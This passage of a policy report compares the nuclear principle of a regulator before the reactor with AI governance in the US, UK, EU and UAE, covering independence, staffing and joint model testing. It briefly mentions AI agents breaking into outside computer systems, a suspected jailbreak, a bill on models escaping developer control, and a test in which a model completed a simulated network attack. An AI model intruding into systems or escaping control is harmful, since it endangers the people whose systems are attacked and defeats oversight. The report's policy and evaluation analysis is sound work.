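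Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which makes a federal AI law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. But Trump can veto any bill, and most need 60 votes in the Senate (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*).

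Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the federal government block some AI models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a model would have to be foreseeably capable of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The government would therefore have to prove the danger, whereas an applicant for a nuclear licence has to prove safety.

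### Britain: a testing body without powers

Britain has invested more than most countries in the ability to examine models. Its institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the most powerful models before their release. The government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or to hold one back, so Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the British and EU institutes as having direct oversight of frontier models fits only the EU's.

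In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but the government has not yet introduced such a law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His immediate plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that officials could identify and review serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also thought any reporting duty might fall only on the essential services that AI harms, not on the AI companies.

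An institute that relies on goodwill can lose access to the models it tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. By October the British institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. FANR could refuse to license Barakah if ENEC withheld a document, but the British institute had no comparable power, and most of the models it wants to examine belong to American companies.

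The best argument for the British approach is that it builds competence first, as the IAEA asks a new nuclear state's regulator to do before the state signs a reactor contract. If Parliament did pass a law, the institute's staff would already know the models. But the nuclear regulator trains towards a date by which it must be able to refuse a licence, and the British institute has no such date.

### The Emirates: one state, two technologies

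The UAE came late to both nuclear power and AI, so it allows a comparison within a single state.

| | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | April 2008, promising an independent regulator | October 2017, with the appointment of a minister for AI |
| Regulator or testing body | FANR, September 2009 | National AI Test and Validation Lab, May 2026 |
| First large commitment | Barakah contract, December 2009 | Falcon 180B, September 2023 |
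| Large construction | Barakah, from July 2012 | Data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, announced May 2025 |
| Binding law | September 2009 | None on general-purpose models |

The UAE had its nuclear regulator three months before its first large commitment to nuclear power, but it had no AI testing body until 32 months after its first large commitment to AI. The state is deeply involved in both programmes. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which built the Falcon models, belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. The planned data centre campus would draw up to five gigawatts, nearly the full output of Barakah's four reactors.

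The government is also a large customer. Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027, according to Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them*. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported that the emirate agreed the deals in November 2026.

The UAE now has a public lab that tests AI models. The government's Cyber Security Council governs it, and two companies, Cisco and Open Innovation AI, helped set it up. The lab serves government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and private organisations that deploy AI at scale, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. Its staff can test and certify models, AI agents and applications before customers deploy them, using largely automated attacks and checks that Open Innovation AI (2026) describes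 in its own announcement. The lab therefore seems to be a certification service for organisations that use AI. A gate on release would also bind developers, so that TII, for example, could not release a Falcon model until the lab approved it.

Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the UAE's president and heads the research council, gave the fullest explanation of this approach at a conference in October 2026. His main reason was competition: "Nobody is going to slow down," he said, so a state that waited for the right form of governance would wait alone. He also argued that officials should keep updating safety standards as the technology changes, because fixed rules would go out of date. He called a bold and agile regulator the UAE's key advantage. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked how one government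 could be investor, regulator, customer and builder at once, he acknowledged the tension but rejected waiting.

Al Bannai thinks a model's builder should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wants independent reviews and common benchmarks. He disagrees with the nuclear rule about timing. The UAE's nuclear planners were also in a hurry, and they still passed a law before they signed a contract. But competition is a stronger reason for haste in AI than it was in nuclear power, because a model can become obsolete within months if a rival releases a better one, whereas a reactor in another country did not make Barakah less valuable.

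It is a weaker reason for TII than for OpenAI, though. Al Bannai said that TII first competed at the frontier and then turned to smaller, specialised models. Its Falcon-H1 family goes up to 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth the size of Falcon 180B. Small models probably need less oversight, so this shift weakens both the case for a frontier regulator in the UAE and the argument that the country cannot afford one. The deals with OpenAI strengthen the case for a regulator, because they bring a foreign company's models into public services. Al Bannai warned that a country that cannot see inside an imported model is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". FANR dealt with much the same problem when it had to judge a Korean reactor.

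Another reason, which Al Bannai did not give, is that the UAE had no foreign AI regulator to copy. FANR had borrowed rules and hired experienced staff from abroad. When TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, no state had even an AI safety institute, and the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The UAE could have written its own law, but it could not have hired experienced AI regulators to enforce it.

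### Builders first, regulators later

In the order of building and regulating, the states that lead in AI resemble the first nuclear states more than the newcomers. The United States started its first reactor in 1942 and had no separate nuclear regulator until 1975. Britain opened its first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, in 1956 and passed a licensing law for commercial reactors in 1959, two years after a fire in a reactor at Windscale. The regulator-before-reactor rule for newcomers came half a century after the first nuclear power stations.

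By that standard, governments have not been especially slow with AI. Britain took about three years to regulate reactors after Calder Hall opened, and the EU's AI rules began to apply 37 months after BLOOM's release. But developers released several generations of models in those 37 months, so a regulator that starts three years late has more to catch up on in AI than with reactors.

The first builders in both fields also tended to act after something had gone wrong. The Windscale fire preceded Britain's licensing law, a suspected jailbreak preceded the American directive, and Narayan's plans followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Newcomers' regulators can learn from other countries' accidents, as FANR did from Fukushima.

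The newcomers' experience is therefore a poor guide to what the United States should have done in 2020, when there was no AI regulator to learn from, but it is more useful to a state that starts a national model programme now. Such a state could send staff to the British institute or adapt the EU's rules, much as FANR adapted American ones. An EU member state that starts a programme already has the Commission as a regulator, so it follows the newcomers' order by default. A state outside the EU would have to set up a regulator first, and it could get only limited help. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and neither it nor the British institute has had to decide whether to license a model.

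## Keeping the regulator apart from the promoter

A regulator set up years before the reactor contract is of little use if the promoter can tell it what to decide. It may find every defect in a design and still have to approve the design. Independence is therefore about as important to the regulator-before-reactor rule as timing.

In GSG-12, a safety guide on organising and staffing a regulator, the IAEA gives two reasons for independence. Regulators need to make and enforce judgements without pressure from interests that conflict with safety. They also need the public's trust, which depends on whether people see them as independent of the industry and of the agencies that promote it. The guide adds that independence depends greatly on competent staff. Even when the law protects their jobs, officials who cannot check an operator's calculations have to rely on the operator to get them right.

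The IAEA bases its case for separation on experience, much of it from the United States and Japan, which both ran commercial reactors for many years without a separate regulator.

### The split of the US Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and its first priority was nuclear weapons. According to the *History* page on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) website, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private business and required the AEC to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry, which the NRC calls a difficult goal.

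The two tasks came into conflict in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts wrote in a letter that it lacked the evidence to say the plant would be safe there. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports.

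The AEC's safety research also suffered. In hearings that began in 1972, several of its own researchers testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor core from melting if a pipe breaks. The AEC also sponsored a large study of the probability of reactor accidents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes the study as part of an effort to restore the credibility of civilian nuclear power. The study helped establish a method of risk analysis that engineers still use, but it relied on uncertain data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979.

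Critics widely saw a conflict of interest in the AEC both promoting and regulating nuclear power, as the NRC acknowledges in a summary of its first 50 years. After the 1973 oil crisis, supporters of nuclear power also wanted a split. President Richard Nixon hoped that a separate licensing agency would approve plants faster. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The Act gave regulation to the NRC and research and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Both agencies began work on 19 January 1975.

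Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC. Officials may keep a promoting agency's outlook long after a law has moved them out of it.

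### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose energy agency promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs in the ministry during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work but could not issue or refuse a licence.

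An IAEA team reviewed NISA in 2007 and judged it effectively independent of the energy agency, though it suggested making this clearer in law. Less than four years later, a tsunami cut power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's favourable verdict on FANR in 2011 came from the same kind of review, so it deserves some caution.

An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). According to the commission, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but NISA had not ordered TEPCO to fix the problem.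 In the 1990s, officials considering whether to require protection against long power cuts had asked the utilities to help write the reasons for not requiring it.

These findings support separation, but they do not show how much separation alone would have helped. The commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and TEPCO had its own reasons to delay spending. A separate regulator with the same staff might have made the same mistakes. The strongest evidence for separation is the request to the utilities, in which officials asked the companies they regulated to supply the argument against regulation.

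Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and attached it to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first such refusal, at a time when the government wanted more reactors running.

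### Six tests of independence

GSR Part 1 requires a regulator to be free of pressure from political circumstances, economic conditions, government departments and the companies it regulates. Since this freedom can never be complete, the IAEA uses the term "effective independence", meaning that the regulator can set standards, license, inspect and enforce without improper pressure. The IAEA's guidance and model laws are detailed enough to turn this definition into six tests.

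The regulator's reporting line is the easiest part of this separation to check. In its handbook on nuclear legislation, the IAEA proposes that the regulator answer to a president, prime minister or minister who is not responsible for promotion. It notes that many people favour having the regulator report directly to the top of government. This helps only if the person at the top is not the project's main backer, a condition the UAE and Belarus did not meet.

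The handbook offers model clauses for appointing and dismissing the regulator's leaders. Under these, a president or prime minister appoints the leaders for a fixed number of years, with the approval of a body such as parliament, and may remove them only for malfeasance, abuse of office or a crime. Refusing a licence is therefore not grounds for dismissal.

The third test is the budget. GSG-12 allows a regulator to be funded partly by fees but not to depend on fines, which would reward it for finding violations. No part of government that promotes or operates nuclear technology should decide or approve the regulator's budget. The regulator should also be able to move money between its own activities.

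The IAEA expects the regulator to control its own hiring and to keep enough experts to assess outside advice, which must be free of conflicts of interest. Few regulators of any kind manage staff conflicts strictly. An OECD survey found that over half of regulators placed no limits on the jobs their professional staff could hold before or after working for them.

The regulator must be able to withhold, suspend or revoke a licence on its own authority. This power matters most, because the other protections exist so that the regulator can use it. The regulator should also publish its decisions with their legal and technical reasons, and have unrestricted access to the press and the public. Publication makes interference easier to notice, because a minister who overrules the experts has to contradict a written record.

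GSG-12 says that a regulator's independence does not imply an adversarial relationship with the industry, and the IAEA wants a newcomer's regulator to keep helping to coordinate the national programme. The regulator may therefore attend meetings with promoters, as long as the promoters cannot control its decisions, its budget or its leaders' jobs.

### Three AI bodies under the same tests

The EU's AI Office comes closest to a regulator, since it carries out the Commission's regulatory work on general-purpose models. It also most resembles the old Japanese arrangement. The Commission placed it inside its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and told it to support European AI as well as supervise models. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, has "tech sovereignty" in her title. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories",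 large computing centres where European companies could train models that the same office would supervise.

The AI Office's dual mission differs somewhat from that of Japan's ministry, which promoted the companies that it regulated. Most of the leading models that the AI Office supervises come from American companies. Its promotional task gives it a reason to be lenient towards a European developer such as Mistral, but no obvious reason to be lenient towards OpenAI. American companies might even argue that it has a reason to be too strict with them. Suspicion of either bias would damage the trust that the IAEA wants regulators to have.

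The EU has some safeguards. Its commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangerous models, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's court. But while the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, it has no comparable rule separating the Commission's supervisors from its promoters. Moving the office into a separate agency would answer most of this criticism, though it would take new legislation and the office might lose some of its expert staff.

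Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract data centres and spread the use of AI. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British infrastructure and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. The department was therefore seeking investment and access for the institute in the same negotiation, though no evidence has emerged that this softened any test result.

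The institute has also hired from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at Google DeepMind. Such hires quickly gave the institute expertise, much as foreign recruits did for FANR, but they make rules on staff moving to and from industry more important.

CAISI, the American AI testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, including AI. When the department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it also asked it to be the industry's main contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A few months later CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof of American leadership. The evaluation may have been sound, but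 a nuclear regulator that helped to sell its country's reactors in this way would not meet the IAEA's requirements for independence.

| Test | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to someone without a promotional task | No, it is in the department that supports European AI | No, it is in the technology ministry | No, it is in the Commerce Department |
| Fixed term and protection from dismissal for its head | No fixed term, though the head has the job protection of an EU official | No | No |
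| Budget outside the promoter's control | No, the Commission allocates it | No, the ministry allocates it | Partly, since Congress votes the money but the department requests and manages it |
| Staff rules that limit conflicts of interest | Partly, through general rules for EU officials | Partly, through civil service rules | Partly, through federal ethics law |
| Power to refuse | Partly, since the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not license its release | No | No |
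| Duty to publish | Partly, since the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk | No, it chooses what to publish | No, it chooses what to publish |

None of the three fully meets any test. But the British and American bodies were not given the job of issuing licences, so the power to refuse is the wrong test of whether they have been captured. Protection from dismissal also matters less for an official who cannot block a release, although it could still protect one who wanted to publish a bad result.

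The other tests still apply, and publication matters more for a testing body than for a licensing body. A nuclear regulator can stop a project without saying much in public, whereas a testing body can influence a release only through what it tells the developer, ministers or the public. If ministers and developers can both keep its findings private, it has very little influence left. The IAEA's tests also presuppose access, but an institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle with them even without pressure from ministers.

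Britain's priority would be a legal right to obtain models and publish findings, which it could establish before making any decision about licensing. A new AI regulator with power over releases would need all six protections from the start, because it would come under pressure as soon as it had a difficult case.

### The NRC after 2025

The United States, which split the AEC, has since loosened some of the NRC's protections. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk, and the related rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The stated aim was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

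The administration argued that the NRC had become so averse to small risks that it ignored the benefits of nuclear power. Of the reactors authorised since 1978, only two had entered commercial operation. Members of both parties in Congress shared the concern and had voted in 2024 for a law to speed up licensing. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) describes energy security and economic growth as the administration's goals. Its recommendations include reassessing the rule on doses, but also giving key NRC offices enough staff and developing a supply of new recruits.

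The figure of two reactors is weaker evidence than it appears. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC issued combined licences to build and operate 14 large reactors. Their owners finished only two and abandoned or never started the rest, mostly because of cost. The NRC's reviews were slow and expensive, but faster ones would not have made most of those reactors affordable.

Guerra and Khlaaf explain the reform differently. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to relax long-established safety standards, and that governments have used a supposed AI arms race to justify reducing regulators' independence. They cite estimates that AI will need another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor provides about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They also warn that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms whose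 power they want to buy, which could create conflicts of interest.

Trump's order names AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply, but the campaign to speed up the NRC is older than the AI boom, and many of its supporters want cleaner or more secure energy. AI's demand for power has probably strengthened an existing campaign, which is a more modest claim than the one in the report's subtitle, *The Undermining of Nuclear Regulation in Service of AI*.

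The effect on independence is easier to establish than the motive. A deadline alone does not make a regulator dependent. FANR took 19 months to review the plans to build Barakah, about as long as Trump allows, although it could draw on a Korean evaluation. Dismissing commissioners is more serious. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal in the 1974 act. An order from February 2025 had already required the NRC and other independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review.

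The administration argues that voters can hold only the president to account, so he must be able to direct and remove officials who use executive power. The IAEA also wants regulators to be accountable, but through audits, published reviews and reports to the highest levels of government. Under its model clauses, Hanson would have kept his seat. The remaining commissioners may still judge reactors on their merits, but they now know that a president can dismiss one of them without grounds those clauses would accept.

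### The charge of a double standard

Newcomers can fairly say that established nuclear states ask them for a separation those states did not make at the start themselves. The United States had commercial nuclear power for 17 years before it opened a separate regulator. Britain's nuclear inspectors worked in the ministry responsible for power until 1975, almost two decades after the Calder Hall nuclear power station opened. Japan separated its regulator from its promoter 46 years after its first commercial reactor, and France made its regulator legally independent only in 2006.

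The IAEA has a mixed record too. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* that a peer review team advised the agency to consider formalising arrangements for the continued independence of the internal regulator that oversees radioactive material in its own laboratories. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's mission to both promote and control nuclear technology. A national regulator with both roles would be in a worse position than the IAEA, which does not license power reactors and so never has to refuse a licence to one it has promoted.

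Defenders of the rule reply that it is a lesson from these mistakes, and the history supports them. Congress split the AEC after two decades of complaints, and Japan created its new authority after a disaster. A newcomer that copied the early American system would be adopting an arrangement that the United States abandoned. The IAEA also reviews established states, and the report of its mission to Britain, IAEA (2024), has a section on the regulator's establishment and independence. Even if the advice were hypocritical, that would not make it wrong, because an unsafe reactor harms the newcomer's own people first.

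The reply is weaker when a state abandons the lesson while recommending it to others. GSG-12 says that a country significantly extending its nuclear programme should follow the guidance as if setting up a new regulator. The American plan to quadruple nuclear capacity surely qualifies, so the United States should now meet the standard for newcomers, with protected commissioners and a regulator free of political pressure. A president in a newcomer state who wants to dismiss a difficult regulator can cite the United States as a precedent.

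The charge of a double standard is even stronger in AI. The leading states still keep their testing bodies inside ministries that promote AI, so if they asked the UAE to separate its AI regulator from its AI investors, they would be asking for a separation that none of them has made. They would also gain from slowing a competitor, whereas countries that sell reactors usually want the newcomer to succeed. A newcomer could still adopt the rule for its own protection.

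## How a new regulator becomes competent

Besides legal protection from ministers, a regulator needs staff who can understand a safety analysis. New nuclear states start with few such people, so they borrow staff, rules and reviews from countries that already run reactors. In SSG-16, the IAEA accepts outside help, such as paying others to check calculations and inspection results, but advises that the regulator's own staff fully understand the basis of every safety decision it makes. A new regulator has only a few years to reach that level.

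### Staff numbers and lead times

A 2022 IAEA report on the resources newcomers need estimated the work a new regulator has to do, though it did not recommend a headcount. A group of experts agreed on the effort required for more than 200 tasks in a two-reactor programme, then compared the results with published data and figures from newcomers. All the preparation comes to just over 7,700 person-years, of which the regulator needs just under 20%, or roughly 1,500. The IAEA assumed five years for Phase 2 and seven for Phase 3, so the regulator would need around 120 people on average, including consultants and other outside experts.

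Two jobs take up most of that effort. Writing the regulations and the rest of the legal framework takes about 500 person-years, most of them the regulator's. Reviewing licence applications and inspecting factories and the building site takes just over 600, about three quarters of them for the reviews. By the time of the operating licence, the second job alone occupies about 70 people.

IRDP, a programme that helps new nuclear regulators, gives a lower estimate in its planning paper *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support for Startup*. The estimate covers only the regulator's own staff.

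| | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA estimate | Around 120 on average | Two reactors over 12 years, including outside experts |
| IRDP estimate | About 40, then about 70 | Staff to license the first reactor, then the second |
| Belarus | 37 from 2008 to 2012, 82 from 2013 | Regulator only; its support organisations had 20 people, later 50 |
| UAE | 128 in 2011, about 251 in 2022 | All of FANR, including its work on radiation sources |

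The staffing figures Belarus gave the IAEA for its regulator stay the same for years at a time, so they probably count approved posts rather than employees. The figure was still 37 in 2012, when Belarus signed its main contract with Russia, and more than doubled in 2013, when the first concrete was poured. The 2012 staff was nearly enough to license one reactor by IRDP's estimate, but well short by the IAEA's, even with the 20 people in the regulator's support organisations.

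Hiring takes longer than governments may expect. IRDP suggests recruiting at least five people a year, and at that rate a regulator needs eight years to reach 40 staff, while Phase 2 lasts three to seven years. A regulator that opens at the start of a five-year Phase 2 would have to recruit eight people a year, and its last recruits would still be in training when the operator invited bids. The senior managers the government identified in Phase 1 therefore need to start learning before the regulator opens.

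Those managers have to decide how they will regulate before they can know whom to hire. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator writes detailed technical rules and checks that the operator follows them. Writing and updating those rules takes many people. Under a goal-setting approach, the regulator sets safety targets and lets the operator choose how to meet them, which requires fewer rules. The IAEA warns that this approach also requires very competent people in the regulator, its support organisation and the operator, because they have to work out whether an unfamiliar solution meets the target. Goal-setting is therefore probably harder for inexperienced staff, although it may look like less work to a newcomer.

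### What a newcomer can borrow

A new regulator can get help most quickly from experienced people. The IAEA advises newcomers to hire foreign specialists and send trainees abroad until their own universities offer suitable courses. Its Milestones guidance also recommends that foreign staff work beside local ones and that local staff spend time at foreign regulators. FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, did this on a large scale, bringing in senior staff from established regulators.

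Technical support organisations provide skills that a small regulator cannot keep in-house. IRDP recommends a domestic organisation for recurring work, such as running the computer codes that model an accident, and for busy periods such as a licence review. The regulator can turn to the IAEA or contractors for skills it rarely needs.

A new regulator has less work to do in reviewing a plant's design if another country has already licensed a plant of the same design, called a reference plant. The IAEA expects the new regulator to rely heavily on the original review in the supplier's country and to concentrate its own effort on the site. The regulator should still study the design enough to understand it for itself.

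A newcomer can also adopt the supplier country's rules. According to the IAEA, many past importers did this because the supplier knew the requirements in detail and the plant already had a licence under them. American regulations, for instance, require emergency cooling to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C after a pipe breaks. A newcomer that copies this limit doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it.

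The regulator that licensed the reference plant can explain to a newcomer how it reached its decisions. It can also share what it knows about the quality of particular manufacturers, so the newcomer's inspectors know which factories to visit first. *Role of the Regulatory Authority* (Viktorsson, 2013), a set of slides for an IAEA training course, lists FANR's agreements with three Korean bodies and with the American, Finnish and French regulators.

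Finally, the newcomer has to train people to replace those it has borrowed. The IAEA wants consultants to fill short-term gaps while the regulator builds its own expertise. It advises governments to arrange for trainees to return from abroad, and to offer them good salaries and careers once they do. The regulator is likely to compete with the operator for engineers, so the IAEA asks the NEPIO to check that the two offer comparable pay.

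### The risks of borrowing

A regulator that copies a rule without understanding the reason for it cannot tell whether the rule suits its own site, or what to do when an operator asks for an exception. The 2022 IAEA report therefore says that even a newcomer that bases its regulations on another country's will need "considerable regulatory effort". The newcomer also has to keep up as the other country changes its rules. If it later buys a reactor from a different supplier, it may have to reconcile two regulatory systems.

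Dependence on outside experts is harder to fix. Foreign experts can leave, and consultants take their knowledge with them when a contract ends. The regulator may also have nobody on staff who can tell good advice from bad. The IAEA is most concerned about over-reliance on outside experts when they disagree about rare but severe events, such as extreme natural hazards. In those cases it advises the regulator to make the more cautious decision. Officials who have never analyzed such events themselves may not notice the disagreement.

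Relying on the regulator in the supplier's country adds a conflict of interest. That regulator may be independent of the company that designed the reactor, but its government usually wants the sale. A newcomer that draws on its work, as FANR drew on the Korean evaluation, also inherits any mistake it fails to spot. One of the three policy discussions in the IAEA's 2011 review of FANR was about the regulator in the country of origin.

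The home regulator has a strong reason to be careful because its own people live near the reference plant, so the newcomer can give its review some weight. The review is least reliable where the newcomer's conditions differ from those at home, so the IAEA wants the new regulator to examine the site closely.

A newcomer can also borrow from several countries, as FANR did, whereas Bangladesh relied mainly on Russia. The IAEA recommends starting from its own standards because they do not favour any supplier. It also wants a regulator's advisers to be independent of any support the operator receives, which is difficult in a country with one small group of nuclear experts.

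### What an AI regulator could borrow

A state that sets up an AI regulator now can borrow some specialists from other governments, but few have a team large enough to lend anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the American testing body, CAISI, need their own specialists. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it needs lawyers and policy officials as well as technical staff. No country has former AI licensing officials, so the experienced recruits are people who have built or tested models. Most of them work for a handful of companies, many of them American, and are expensive to hire.

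Private AI evaluators are the closest match to nuclear technical support organisations. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, and Apollo Research in London test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before release. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating such risks. A smaller state could also contract for outside help.

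Many evaluators depend on the companies they test, however. IRDP warns new nuclear regulators to watch for conflicts of interest when an adviser also serves the companies they regulate. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has received free model access and computing credits from them and depends on their cooperation. A regulator that hired METR or a similar firm would need its own legal right of access to the models, so that the evaluator could report bad results without losing that access.

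Software tools are easier to borrow. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its framework for running tests on AI models, as free software. A new testing body can download it and repeat other institutes' published tests, which saves it months of programming. It still needs people who can tell whether a low score means that a model lacks an ability or that the tester drew it out poorly.

Agreed rules would help a new AI regulator most, but there are few to adopt. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations. Those rules rest on decades of operating experience, and a national regulator can enforce them as they are or adapt them. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work but does not set a safety level that models must meet. The EU's code of practice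 for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific about severe risks but largely leaves developers to define how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator can use the American limit for fuel tubes to judge safety in one part of a reactor accident, but it can't use the AI Act's computing threshold to judge whether a model is safe. Until states agree on some safety limits for AI, a new regulator would have to write its own or accept the developers'.

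There is also no reference model, meaning one that a state has licensed as safe after a full safety review that another regulator could read and rely on. China's security assessments come closest, but they deal largely with illegal content and data, and China does not publish them as safety cases for others to use. A model's release in the United States shows that its developer was willing to sell it, which is much less than FANR could learn from the Korean licence for Shin Kori 3.

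### Joint testing

AI testing bodies work together. In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed the network, which Britain coordinates, to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

The network's first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, which anyone can download, run and modify. Teams in different countries gave it the same kinds of questions and compared scores. Small differences in how they set up the tests changed the results. In a second exercise, which covered ten languages, safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

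These exercises work well as training, since a new institute can find errors in its methods by comparing its scores with a stronger institute's. They are much less useful as a substitute for a licence review. The members were testing their methods, not deciding whether to approve a model's release, and the first exercises used open-weight models that the public could already download.

The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. As in the cooperation between FANR and the Korean regulator, two public bodies examined the same product before people could buy it. But both developers had agreed to take part, and the Trump administration's later block on foreign testing bodies showed that such access can end. A newcomer that relied on a foreign institute's results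 would depend on that institute's access as well as its skill.

### What competence costs in Britain

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government funded with £100 million in 2023. It has since reported a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

The institute has close to the number of technical staff that the IAEA's estimate implies for a new nuclear regulator. But the nuclear regulator has to write rules, license the plant and inspect it, while the institute mostly tests and researches models. A British AI regulator with licensing duties would therefore need a good deal more staff.

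Money is harder to compare. In the 2022 IAEA report, Belarus put its state spending on its regulator and NEPIO at about $30 million, apparently for all of 2007 to 2019. The British institute spends more than that every year. The Belarusian figure is rough, since the same note lists $2.5 billion for scientific support, while the yearly entries add up to about $5 million. Wages also differ greatly between the two countries, which is why the IAEA counts work in person-years. Still, AI specialists cost more than most nuclear engineers, and a state that wanted a British-style institute would probably pay several times what Belarus paid.

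The institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies can offer. The IAEA's advice to match the operator's pay is realistic when the operator is a state electricity company, but few governments could match salaries at OpenAI.

That spending has paid for some of the most demanding public tests of AI. One is a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in some attempts.

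The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute cautioned that the result did not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one. A regulator needs staff who can make this kind of judgement. A less experienced official might have read three successes out of ten as proof that the model could attack any company, or as proof that it usually failed.

### Tests that wear out

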